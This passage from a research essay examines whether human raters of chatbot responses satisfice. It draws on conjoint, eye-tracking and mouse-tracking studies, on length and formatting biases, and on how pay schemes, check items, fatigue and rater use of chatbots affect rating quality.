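About 4,100 Mechanical Turk workers then chose between candidates for the US Senate who were described with 0 to 35 filler attributes. The researchers did not test the additional fillers in advance but had good reason to think they were unrelated. Without filler, sharing a candidate's party made people 19.8 percentage points more likely to choose that candidate, and this effect never fell below 14.7 points as fillers were added. In a second sample of 2,786 people, the effect of sharing a candidate's position on same-sex marriage fell further, from 19.0 points without filler to 12.2 with 35 fillers.

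People can easily ignore the name of a school. In a second study, 3,307 people chose between hotel rooms, and the added attributes were ones guests might care about, such as pillow material.

| Attribute | No added attributes | 18 added attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean view instead of mountain view | +17.5 points | +8.2 points |
| King bed and small couch instead of queen bed and large couch | +9.8 points | +3.7 points |
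| Paid fast internet instead of free standard internet | −30.3 points | −13.1 points |

All three effects fell by more than half, but their order stayed the same and their relative sizes changed little. Bansak and colleagues attribute the decline to satisficing and stress that a researcher would still reach the same conclusions about what matters most.

Some of the decline could occur even if people weighed every attribute. Someone who cares about both the view and the pillows will sometimes choose a mountain view with better pillows over an ocean view, so each attribute affects fewer choices as the list grows. But participants also rated each room separately, and the effects on these ratings fell in a similar way. A careful person who adds up a room's merits would give an ocean view the same number of extra points however long the list was, so weaker attention probably explains part of the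 decline.

### What people look at

An experiment at Duke University used eye-tracking to find out why the effects hold up so well. The 122 participants made 120 choices between presidential candidates, shown in tables with two or three candidates and 5, 8 or 11 attributes. The smallest table had 10 cells and the largest had 33.

On average, participants looked at 71% of the cells in the smallest table (about 7 cells) and 45% in the largest (about 15). Their choices changed little. Strongly supporting gun control instead of strongly opposing it raised a candidate's chances of being chosen by 52 percentage points in the smallest table and 46 in the largest, a difference well within the margin of error.

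Participants looked most at the three policy positions, which also had the largest effects on their choices. The match was looser for individuals. The researchers ranked the attributes separately for each person, first by how often the person looked at them and then by how much they affected the person's choices, and the typical correlation between the two rankings was 0.32.

These results fit the effort–accuracy model well. People skipped more than half of a large table and still chose in much the same way, because they mostly skipped what mattered little to them. They were satisficing by survey theory's definition, since they did not retrieve all the information, but this did little harm to the conclusions drawn from their choices.

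Participants became more selective with practice. In the smallest table, they looked at about 75% of the cells on the first choice and 70% on the twentieth. Earlier eye-tracking research on choices between coffee makers also found that people look at less information as an experiment goes on, and that they look more at the attributes that matter to them. A decline in reading over a session can therefore be a sign of growing efficiency or of fatigue, and the falling share of cells alone is not enough to tell which.

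### Stable averages and unreliable choices

Average effects can remain stable even if many individual choices are unreliable. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published conjoint studies and closely reproduced their results. Yet across 13 surveys with 9,472 participants, people who saw the same pair of options twice within moments picked the same option only about 75% of the time, halfway between random choice and perfect consistency.

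That figure gives an estimate of the error in a single choice. Suppose people pick the option they do not prefer with probability τ, independently each time. Their two choices match if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − τ)² + τ² = 0.75

The solution below one half is τ ≈ 0.15, so roughly one choice in seven goes against the person's preference. If τ is the same for all pairs, these errors multiply every average effect by 1 − 2τ, or about 0.71, which preserves the effects' relative sizes. A true effect of 28 points would appear as 20. If errors are more common for some pairs than for others, the distortion is harder to predict, and Clayton and colleagues warn that correcting it can weaken a result or reverse its sign.

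The steady effects over 30 choices therefore show that errors did not become much more common, but not how common they were at the start. Clayton and colleagues found substantial error even among highly attentive participants. Some of it may come from pairs that people find almost equally good, where they could easily choose differently on a second look.

### From tables to long responses

Conjoint experiments offer some reassurance that repetition alone won't ruin preference data. They provide much weaker evidence about long responses, because a rater who skips a paragraph usually doesn't know what was in it, while a conjoint table makes it easy to skip only irrelevant information. Every row has a label, so a person who doesn't care about a candidate's favorite sport can ignore that row without reading it. In the experiments with 30 and 120 choices, the rows also stayed in the same order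 for a whole series, so people could learn where to look.

Headings slightly reduce the effort of comparing two responses. If both have a section on deadlines, the rater can go straight to those sections and compare them. But a heading only gives a section's topic, so the rater still has to read the section to learn whether the deadline is right.

The tables were also short. The longest had 39 attributes for each of two candidates, or 78 entries of a few words each. Two 600-word responses contain 1,200 words of connected text. Bansak and colleagues note that choosing between Senate candidates is a familiar task, and that less familiar choices are likely to be harder.

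Finally, the information in a conjoint table is true by design, so a participant only has to decide how much they care about an ocean view, not whether the room has one. A rater comparing AI responses has to find the errors, so even a strong preference for accuracy doesn't help with an error they never read.

A researcher could measure how much the format matters by showing the same hotel rooms to some people as tables and to others as 600-word descriptions, varying where the view and the internet charge appear. If these attributes had about as much effect in the descriptions as in the tables, that would show that people can find what matters to them in prose too. If the effects were much smaller in the descriptions, and smallest when the details came near the end, the robustness of conjoint experiments would depend heavily on the table format.

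## What raters do with long responses

Satisficing theory predicts that raters will leave a larger share of the text unread as responses get longer. Testing this requires a record of what the raters looked at, because preference data contain only their choices.

### Reading through a blur

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, a dataset that records how raters read the responses they compare. The researchers took 1,000 prompts, each with two responses, from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset, and had three raters judge each pair. They recruited 300 raters on Prolific and paid them $3 each for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The text was blurred, and raters moved the mouse over words to reveal them. The software logged the pointer's position, and the researchers counted a word as read if the pointer stayed on it for at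 least 160 milliseconds.

By this measure, raters read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of the words in the prompts. These figures exaggerate how much raters skipped, because readers pass quickly over words such as "the". The difference between the two responses is more informative. On average, raters skipped 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, although the chosen responses were slightly longer. The paper does not define a skipped word, but the count must leave out many unread words, since 45% of an average response would be about 60 words. Raters rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response and skipped more and more toward the end, especially in responses they rejected.

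Raters went back to text they had already read in 54% of comparisons. They returned to the response they chose in 38% of comparisons and to the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last. The researchers interpret this as a final check before submitting. The pattern also resembles the confirmatory bias in Krosnick's account of order effects.

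Raters who read more did not agree more often, although we might expect them to if skipping made choices worse. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. Raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and had more often gone back and forth between the two responses. Raters seem to have taken extra time more because the comparison was hard than because they were careful.

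However, agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose that, in the landlord example, response B warns about deadlines only in its last sentence. Two raters who stop early may both pick A for its draft letter, and so agree. Two who read to the end may disagree, because only one thinks the warning matters more than the letter. Reading more would then improve the choices without raising agreement. Agreement in PreferRead was also low to begin with, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

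### Did raters reject a response because they had not read it?

Raters may skip the end of a response because they have already seen that it is worse. De Langis and colleagues favor this explanation, which would make skipping mostly harmless. But skipping could also affect which response raters choose. A rater might read one response closely, find it good enough, and read only part of the other. They would then reject the other partly because they had seen fewer reasons to choose it.

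Both explanations predict more skipped words in rejected responses, and PreferRead cannot separate them because the raters chose where to stop reading. A rater's attention to a passage does not show which explanation is right either. In one example, a rater lingered on a strange claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and still chose the response containing it.

An experiment could test whether raters who stop reading early miss something that would change their choice or have already seen enough. It would require some raters, picked at random, to reveal every line of both responses before choosing. If these raters chose responses with strengths near the end more often than other raters did, skipping must have lost those responses some votes. If both groups made the same choices, raters who stopped early had probably seen enough.

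### From 356 words to several pages

The texts in PreferRead were short. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words in total, and no single response was longer than 338 words. The researchers had left out the longest tenth of the items to reduce the burden on raters.

The 356 words take about a minute and a half to read, while two 600-word responses take five minutes. Skipping the last fifth of an average PreferRead response saves about seven seconds. For a 600-word response, it saves half a minute, and a rater can save that time on every comparison of the day. PreferRead shows that raters skip text even when doing so saves little time, but it doesn't show how much more they would skip if it saved a lot. The paper reports how skipping changes from the beginning of a response to the end, but not whether raters left a larger share of the longer responses unread.

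Other features of the study limit what it implies about long rating shifts. Each rater made only ten comparisons, so they had little time to get tired. The responses came from older models, whose blatant mistakes made it easier to reject a response early. Moving a mouse along each line is also slower than normal reading, which may have encouraged raters to stop sooner. Some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down, while others said it helped them focus.

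Webcams allow people to read more naturally, though they track the eyes less precisely. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 Mechanical Turk workers asking chatbots about topics of their choice. In about half the tasks, the workers compared two responses side by side. They gave the early part of a response the most attention. They reached the end of short responses quickly and then reread them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of long ones.

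That looks like the predicted effect of length, but thorough reading would produce a similar pattern. The researchers plotted how far into the text a worker had got against the share of the session that had passed, and even someone who reads every word takes longer to get through a long text. The differences between workers are clearer evidence. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and turned back, and some barely read at all. The last group may originally have been larger, because the researchers removed 24 of 83 workers after checking how much text each had viewed and how well they summarized their conversations.

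Working times can show when a rater is unlikely to have read both responses in full. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories and rated them on six qualities. Reading two such stories takes a little over four minutes at normal speed. The slowest student's median time was 418 seconds per pair, enough to read both stories and reread parts of them. The fastest student's median was 108 seconds. Reading both stories in that time would require a speed of more than 550 words a minute and leave no time for the ratings.

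Interviews can show what raters thought they were doing, which timing and eye movements cannot. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) interviewed six raters for *From Feelings to Metrics*, a study of how people informally test chatbots. The raters had compared responses to programming questions from the viewpoint of a user described as either a novice or an experienced developer. Several said that when responses were especially long, they sometimes skimmed parts and used rules of thumb to decide which was better. Satisficing theory predicts this behavior, which occurred even though the researchers had already excluded the longest responses.

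Agreement also fell where the texts were longer. Two raters picked the same overall winner 94% of the time on average for ordinary questions, but only 40% of the time for questions rewritten to include the user's personal requirements, which tend to produce longer responses. These averages are based on 35 and 24 shared judgments, though, and the rewritten questions were harder in other ways. For example, a rater who reads every word of an algorithm's explanation may still not know whether an experienced developer would want it. The drop therefore fits the prediction that raters judge less well when the task is harder, but it doesn't show that they skipped more of the text.

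### The same pairs three days later

A rater who skims may notice different passages on another day and change their choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days, without being able to see their earlier answers.

| First answer | Pairs | Chose the same response again |
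|---|---|---|
| One response slightly better | 29 | 17 (58.6%) |
| One response much better | 46 | 34 (73.9%) |
| All | 75 | 51 (68.0%) |

If everyone had guessed, at most half of the choices would have matched. If nobody called a repeated pair a tie, the calculation used for repeated conjoint choices gives an error rate of about one choice in five here, compared with about one in seven for conjoint tables. However, people in the conjoint studies saw the same pair again within moments, while the raters here could have changed their minds in the three days between ratings.

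Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, as we would expect if people say "slightly" when two responses are nearly equal. But with so few pairs, chance could easily produce a 15-point gap. The participants were also judging responses to their own past questions, so they knew what they had wanted to find out, while a rater working on a stranger's prompt has to guess. The retest measures only how unstable the choices were, not how much effort went into them.

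### Krosnick's shortcuts, one by one

The table lists the six shortcuts from Krosnick's 1991 paper, with the closest thing a rater could do.

| Shortcut in surveys | A rater's version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first reasonable option | Choose the first acceptable response and neglect the other | No sign of it in short responses |
| Agree with assertions | None, unless the form suggests an answer | No |
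| Endorse the status quo | Favor the current version of the chatbot | Not if raters can't tell which it is |
| Rate everything the same | Give every quality or response the same score | Possible only with separate scores; little sign of it |
| Say "don't know" | Choose a tie or skip the pair | Yes, but many ties are probably sincere |
| Choose at random | Click without reading | Yes, but apparently rare in short tasks |

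Raters who stop at the first acceptable response should favor whichever one they read first. In PreferRead, the software placed the two responses at random, and de Langis and colleagues found no bias toward either position. Their test statistic implies a split of about 50.5% to 49.5% over some 2,940 choices, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. This does not rule out an order effect as small as the average in the Gallup telephone surveys, where people chose the later option about 51.1% of the time.

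A large effect is unlikely. If the other raters split evenly, the share who accepted the first response without considering the second equals the first response's lead over the second. Even at the top of the margin of error, 52.3% to 47.7%, that lead is below 5 points. This assumes that raters found nearly all the responses acceptable and that no others favored the response they had just read.

Evidence from other datasets is weaker. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students compared 720 pairs from the same Anthropic dataset. They preferred response A in 43% of cases and response B in 37%. When they scored the responses one at a time, they gave the top score to 23% of the A responses and 16% of the B responses, so quality may explain the imbalance. The workers whom Chang and colleagues filmed read the left response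 faster than the right one, so position can affect reading even if it doesn't affect choices.

Two survey shortcuts, agreeing with every statement and endorsing the status quo, have no counterpart when raters compare two unlabeled responses. Earlier research found that raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user, but they are reacting to what the response says, whereas a survey respondent who agrees with everything is reacting to the form of the question.

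**Identical ratings.** In PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot conversations, participants first rated the importance of seven qualities of a response. Only 33 of 1,396 people, or 2.4%, gave all seven the same rating, according to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. In the General Social Survey, almost 10% of respondents gave the same rating to all 13 qualities in a child. The comparison makes PRISM participants look more careful than they were, because PRISM used a slider from 0 to 100, on which it takes some care to give two items exactly the same rating. The students' scores for single responses were also spread evenly from 1 to 5, though an overall distribution could hide a few students who gave everything the same score.

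The students chose "no preference" in 20% of comparisons, and participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the two responses about the same in 148 of 821 cases (18%). Many of these ties are probably sincere, because the students gave equal scores at a similar rate when they judged the responses separately. But raters seem to differ in how readily they call a tie. In the study by Itzhak and colleagues, two raters agreed on individual qualities, such as clarity, 55% of the time on ordinary questions, but 79% of the time when ties were excluded.

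**Random choice.** In PreferRead, raters read less than 10% of the text in only 1.9% of comparisons. Some of those may have been accidents, because a rater who clicked too soon could not go back. Choosing without reading was therefore rare, at least among people who made only ten comparisons and knew the software was tracking their mouse.

Ghafouri and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that raters often choose at random. They argue that the inconsistency they found in ratings is systematic and pushes scores in one direction. But on a scale from 0 to 100, guessing can also push scores in one direction. Random clicks average 50, so they lower the overall average wherever careful raters average more than that. When raters choose between two responses shown in random order, guesses favor neither response and pull the result toward an even split.

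### Choosing by length, formatting or tone

Choosing a response by a surface cue may be the shortcut that matters most for raters, but Krosnick's list does not include it. A rater can see at a glance which response is longer or has more headings.

People tend to choose responses with such features. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users, not paid raters, compare anonymous chatbots on their own questions. For each feature, they report how strongly having one standard deviation more of it than the rival response is associated with winning.

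| Feature | Increase in the odds of winning | Chance of winning if otherwise even |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | 8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | 6.8% | 51.6% |

These figures control for the other measured features and for which models wrote the responses. Considered alone, bold text raised the odds by 27%, but responses with a lot of bold text also tend to be longer and have more headings and lists. The strongest association is with variety of vocabulary, which people can notice only by reading, so the associations do not show that voters were careless. Adjusting the site's chatbot ranking for all these features did not make it match outside tests of ability any better, so the features may partly reflect real quality.

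One result does fit the idea of a shortcut. The association with bold text was much weaker when users had exchanged several messages with the chatbots before voting, while the association with vocabulary hardly changed. Users who have spent longer with two chatbots may rely less on how the responses look. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ from other users and ask different questions.

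A preference for length can also be a matter of taste. Chen and colleagues compared PRISM participants' ratings of different responses to the same prompt. Length, formatting and the language of refusals were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures meant to capture qualities the survey asked about, such as factuality. But people differed in how much weight they gave to length, and these differences were fairly stable. The weight was lower among people who had asked for shorter responses in their written comments and higher among those who had asked for longer ones. If raters used length only to avoid reading, we would not expect the weight they gave it to match their requests. However, the median response in PRISM was only 57 words long, and at that size a longer response may simply be more complete.

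Relying on a confident tone is harder to classify as satisficing. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. A rater who skips fact-checking to save effort may rely on tone, but so may a careful rater who has no way to check the facts. A researcher could distinguish the two by writing confident and hesitant versions of the same response, each with and without an error that raters can look up, and giving some raters a reason to work harder. If tone influenced those raters less, it was probably serving as a shortcut.

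### Lawyers and longer responses

An experiment with lawyers comes closer to separating length from quality. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing attorneys to judge responses to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a memo or analyzing a court's order. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the responses at three levels of quality ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate") by asking for more or less depth, precision and completeness. The attorneys chose the response from the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons.

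The better response was longer in 99.3% of these pairs. The attorneys therefore can't have relied on length alone, since always picking the longer response would have made them right nearly every time. They also chose the better response about as often when the difference in length was small (64.0% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference) as when it was large (65.7% in the quarter with the largest).

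In a follow-up, 12 of the attorneys returned to judge 300 pairs they had seen before. The researchers kept the excellent response in each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one, by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent response had 1,400 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version would have about 1,800.

| Comparison | Pairs | Chose the excellent response, original lengths | Chose the excellent response, lengths reversed |
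|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent or intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent or good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference went with length. Let Q be the advantage that the excellent response owes to everything except length, and let L be the advantage from being longer. If being shorter hurts a response exactly as much as being longer helps it, then

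original lengths: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

lengths reversed: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

L is half the difference between the two results, or about 13 percentage points, which leaves about 7 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the excellent response's original 20-point advantage over an even split, though the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

The attorneys may have been right to prefer the longer version of the weaker response, since the model may have used the 800 extra words to add useful analysis. Yang and colleagues stress that their design can't separate the value of the extra content from a liking for length, so even this large effect may not be a bias. The distinction matters for training because reward models can also learn to favor length, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) suggests happened with its English data.

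The attorneys' speed gives some reason to suspect that they took shortcuts. Their median time was 1.92 minutes per comparison. In half of the original pairs, one response was at least 595 words longer than the other, and reading those extra words alone would take about two and a half minutes at normal speed. But each attorney compared the same three responses in all three possible pairs, so they had already seen some of the text by the second comparison. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rules of thumb, such as favoring the longer response, may explain part of the speed.

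Relying on length would have been sensible in the first round, where it almost always identified the better response. In the terms of the effort–accuracy model, this strategy saved effort and lost very little accuracy. An attorney who had learned to trust it would then have chosen the worse response when the researchers reversed the lengths.

A cleaner experiment would pad the weaker response with repetition that adds no information. Attorneys who read both responses closely should rate it lower for the padding, while those who judge by length would still tend to choose it.

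## What changes when the work is paid and checked

Survey respondents are mostly volunteers who lose nothing by giving a poor answer. Krosnick lists reasons they might work hard anyway, such as wanting to express themselves, enjoying the intellectual challenge, or hoping to help a government make better decisions. Others take part only because a course requires it, or feel after a few questions that they have done enough.

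Most of these motives are weaker for raters. Comparing two responses to a stranger's question about a deposit gives them little chance to express themselves. Raters don't choose the prompts, so few will concern a topic they care about. That may not matter much, since Krosnick and Alwin found satisficing no more common among people who considered a question's topic unimportant. Raters may believe that their work improves a chatbot, but they cannot see the effect of any one choice. They also usually have no interviewer to be polite to. But they are paid, and they have reason to fear losing that pay.

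Ability changes too, because developers can choose their raters. A rating project can turn away poor readers, whose answers a survey of the public needs. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the study in which students compared pairs of stories, used seven raters selected from 70 applicants based on their English, their interest in the research and their experience of reviewing stories. Training can also supply some of the ready-made judgments that raters lack. For example, a rater who has learned to put accuracy before tone does not have to decide again for each pair which matters more.

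### Pay by the task and by the hour

In economics, employees shirk when they put in less effort than they agreed to because their employer cannot easily see it. *The Shirking Model* (VanBeselaere, 2004) applies this idea to surveys. In the model, respondents decide how much effort to make by weighing the mental strain against financial and other rewards. Difficulty, ability and motivation matter because they change that strain and those rewards. Money matters much more in this decision for raters than for survey respondents, and the form of the pay can matter as much as the amount.

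The students who compared stories received $100 for 60 pairs however long they took, so a student who spent twice as long on each pair earned half as much per hour. The fastest student's median was 108 seconds per pair, which works out to about $56 an hour. The slowest student's median was 418 seconds, or about $14 an hour.

Raters paid by the hour don't lose income by taking longer on each comparison. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected preference comparisons in seven languages from 15 trained raters at the data company Toloka. The raters earned $25 an hour on average and spent about 12 minutes on each comparison, so each one cost about $5. But a rater paid by the hour can be slow without being careful, so the employer has to inspect the work or set a time limit, and a tight limit brings back the pressure to skim.

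### When care pays for itself

Suppose a project pays by the task, and reading both responses properly takes three minutes longer than skimming them. If the rater could otherwise earn $15 an hour in that time, care costs $0.75 per comparison. The project mixes in check items, tasks with a known answer, which make up 5% of the work and look like all the rest. A careful rater passes 95% of them and a skimming rater passes 65%, a difference of 0.3. For someone who thinks only about money, care pays if

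0.05 × 0.3 × F > $0.75

where F is what the rater loses by failing one check item. The solution is F > $50.

The figure is high because only one comparison in 20 is a check, and a skimming rater passes most checks anyway. Withholding pay for the failed task would be far too small a penalty. Losing the job might be enough. A rater who works 20 hours a week, and whose next best job pays $3 an hour less, would lose $60 in the first week. But a project that dismissed people after a single failure would soon run out of careful raters, since someone who passes 95% of check items still has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten. Raising the share of check items to 20% would lower F to $12.50, but the project would then already know the answer to one in five of the comparisons it paid for.

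Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modeled a general version of this problem, in which the company cannot observe a rater's level of care, θ. In one variant, θ is the share of comparisons that the rater judges properly, and the rater answers the rest at random. The company estimates θ from the rater's answers to n check items. It pays every rater a base wage and adds a bonus if the rater's estimate passes a test. Each rater knows these terms and picks the θ that maximizes the value of the pay minus the burden of the effort.

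To see why this is difficult for the company, suppose the project in the example pays raters a $400 bonus for every 400 comparisons if they pass at least 17 of the 20 check items.

| Comparisons read carefully | Cost of care | Chance of the bonus | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $18 |
| 90% | $270 | 93% | $102 |
| All | $300 | 98% | $94 |

A rater who wants the highest expected gain skims about one comparison in ten. More check items reduce the role of luck, but that makes it safer to aim just above the pass mark. With thousands of check items and the same 85% mark, the rater would need to read only slightly more than two thirds of the comparisons carefully, since 0.65 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.85.

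The company can raise the mark in response. Liu and colleagues prove that even under the best such scheme, the company's loss from not seeing the rater's effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of check items. Going from 25 check items to 100 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.4. If raters did not adjust their effort to the test, the uncertainty in its result would shrink exponentially with n.

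Real workers may not calculate this finely. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of online workers, researchers told one group they would accept work from anyone rated above 70%. These workers still averaged 94%. In another group, the workers knew the threshold was 96%, and 200 of the 267 stopped once they fell below it. The high threshold seems to have affected who stayed more than how well anyone worked. The researchers suggest that workers want to protect their acceptance rate, which follows them from job to job. However, the study predates today's chatbots, and its workers did not have to read two long responses for each answer.

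The $50 calculation omits several things, including this kind of reputation and pride in the work. If a rater values doing a comparison properly at $0.50 for its own sake, the remaining cost of care is $0.25 and F drops to about $17. Raters also rarely know what share of their tasks are checks, and those who overestimate it will work harder than the formula predicts.

### What a check item can catch

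Liu and colleagues draw two rules from their model. A check item should have an answer that nearly everyone would accept, and it should look like the other tasks. They propose using the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they examined, a reward model agreed with the human choice more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most certain.

They tried this with 90 raters on Prolific. Some check items were ordinary comparisons chosen in this way, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option." Raters who got every check item right were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than raters who missed at least one, and the gap was larger when the check items were ordinary comparisons. The researchers suggest that these items influence raters more strongly. But the gap is between raters who passed and raters who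 failed, so it shows that these items are better at sorting raters, and they could be sorting by skill as well as by care.

Items chosen for certainty may also be easy for a satisficer. A reward model tends to be certain when one response is plainly better, and a rater can often see that from the first few lines. If the reward model has learned to favor length, the longer response will usually be marked correct, so a rater who always picks it will pass. Suppose skimming raters pass 90% of such items instead of 65%. Care then raises the chance of passing by only 0.05, and F rises from $50 to $300. To detect satisficing, a project could instead plant an obvious error near the end of the longer, tidier response.

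Another way to check the work is to ask for reasons. Mikhailov and colleagues had raters compare each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and justify each judgment in two or three sentences. The project lead reviewed the submissions in English, French and Spanish, and raters reviewed one another's work in the other four languages. The responses averaged about 220 words, so reading both took around two minutes. Most of the 12 minutes spent on each pair must have gone to checking facts and writing the justifications.

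Judgments still varied despite this much supervision. Raters called the two responses equally natural in 95% of French pairs and 2.5% of Hindi pairs, although the project had translated the same 20 instructions into both languages. The French and Hindi raters may have understood "natural" differently, or some may have treated a tie as the safe answer. When raters did not choose a tie, they preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. This could be an order effect, or the stronger models' responses may have appeared as A more often.

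### Tired raters and practiced raters

Rating projects can last for weeks, which gives both fatigue and practice more time to build up than in a survey. The clearest evidence of decline comes from labeling tweets by sentiment, a much simpler task than comparing responses. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After training, they worked through seven batches. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear increase for two of the three students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that these two were working on autopilot.

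Agreement was related much more closely to how far apart in time the students had labeled the same tweet than to how fast they worked. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their pace had leveled off, so speed does not explain the decline.

| Time between first and last student | Tweets | Agreement |
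|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the later batches coincided with tests and exam preparation, when the students spread their work over more days. They suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time share a context and similar energy. The students may also have sometimes conferred, even though they couldn't see each other's labels, because an agreement of 0.98 is high for something as subjective as sentiment. If so, part of the decline in agreement would be due to less conferring rather than less care.

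The longer runs are also ambiguous. If careful people label tweets in random order, the average run is 1/(1 − Σp²), where p is each label's share of the total. The final dataset was 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so the expected average is 1.6. The early runs averaged slightly less than that and the late ones slightly more, so a modest change in the mix of tweets could explain some of the increase.

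Preference comparisons allow a cleaner test of attention. If software randomly assigns the two responses to positions A and B and ties aren't allowed, a careful rater's runs of identical answers should average 2 in length, whatever the responses contain. An average well above 2 late in a shift would be hard to explain without a loss of attention.

Raters who compared longer texts reported less trouble. Four of the seven students who read 60 pairs of stories said they had felt no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe". The students' pace stayed steady from the first pair to the last. Eleven of the *PRIMEAPE* raters answered a survey about the project, and all of them said they had enjoyed the task, though six found it repetitive. The survey had no questions about fatigue.

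The students' choices matched only 53.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If their reports of feeling fresh are right, tiredness is an unlikely cause. The low agreement may instead reflect differences in taste between stories of similar quality, since an earlier study with the same criteria and larger differences in quality found strong agreement. However, these groups are very small, and the raters were describing themselves to the people who had hired them. Feeling fresh also doesn't rule out satisficing, because skimming helps raters avoid getting tired. A steady pace is compatible with several kinds of reading, as in conjoint experiments, where people look at less information as they gain practice.

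### Letting a chatbot choose

A rater can now paste the prompt and both responses into a chatbot and report its choice, a shortcut that was not available when Krosnick published his list in 1991. This fits the definition of strong satisficing, since the rater skips retrieval and judgment and answers from a convenient cue. But the cue is unusually good, because the chatbot may well have found the better response, whereas an answer picked from a question's wording carries little information.

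That makes the shortcut very hard to deter with check items. If the chatbot passes 95% of them, as a careful rater does, being careful no longer improves the chance of passing, and no value of F makes the extra care worthwhile. The project has to detect chatbot use directly. Some projects do. Cox reported that people training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

The available estimates of how often online workers use language models concern written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Nine of them admitted using AI for parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed some that came from a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience,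 which suggests that others had missed it. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of online workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

The rate of AI use could be higher or lower for preference comparisons. A rater who only has to click has no writing to avoid, but long responses take minutes to read, so using AI saves more time as responses get longer. AI use is also harder to detect when raters only click. The researchers who had noticed it relied mostly on writing style and unusually fast answers, but a rater who clicks leaves no writing and can wait before submitting. Projects that ask for written reasons get more evidence of AI use, but they also give raters more work to hand over to AI. The *PRIMEAPE* guidelines forbid raters to write their reasons with AI.

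A chatbot's choices may even look better than a rater's own. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 online workers each categorized 20 texts from published studies, and they agreed with the studies' human coders less than language models did. A project that ranked its raters by agreement with trusted colleagues could therefore promote those who had used a model to do the work.

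Raters may also lean on a model without trying to save effort. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people from Prolific assign themes to quotes from community conversations. Participants who saw labels suggested by a language model largely adopted them and generally felt more confident, but they worked no faster. For one set of quotes, they averaged between 66 and 91 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds for participants without suggestions. They also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain part of the difference. Participants failed 11.6% of the check items, and suggestions made no significant difference to that rate, so check items would not have revealed how much the model had shaped the answers. Because the researchers supplied the suggestions, the experiment did not measure how often raters would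 seek them out.

### Do experts satisfice less?

Expertise should reduce satisficing in Krosnick's theory, because it makes the task easier. A lawyer who knows the rules on deposits can spot a wrong deadline without looking it up. But in the economic model, experts paid by the task give up more money by reading carefully, because their time is worth more. If the lawyer's time is worth $100 an hour, three extra minutes of reading cost $5, and F rises from $50 to about $333.

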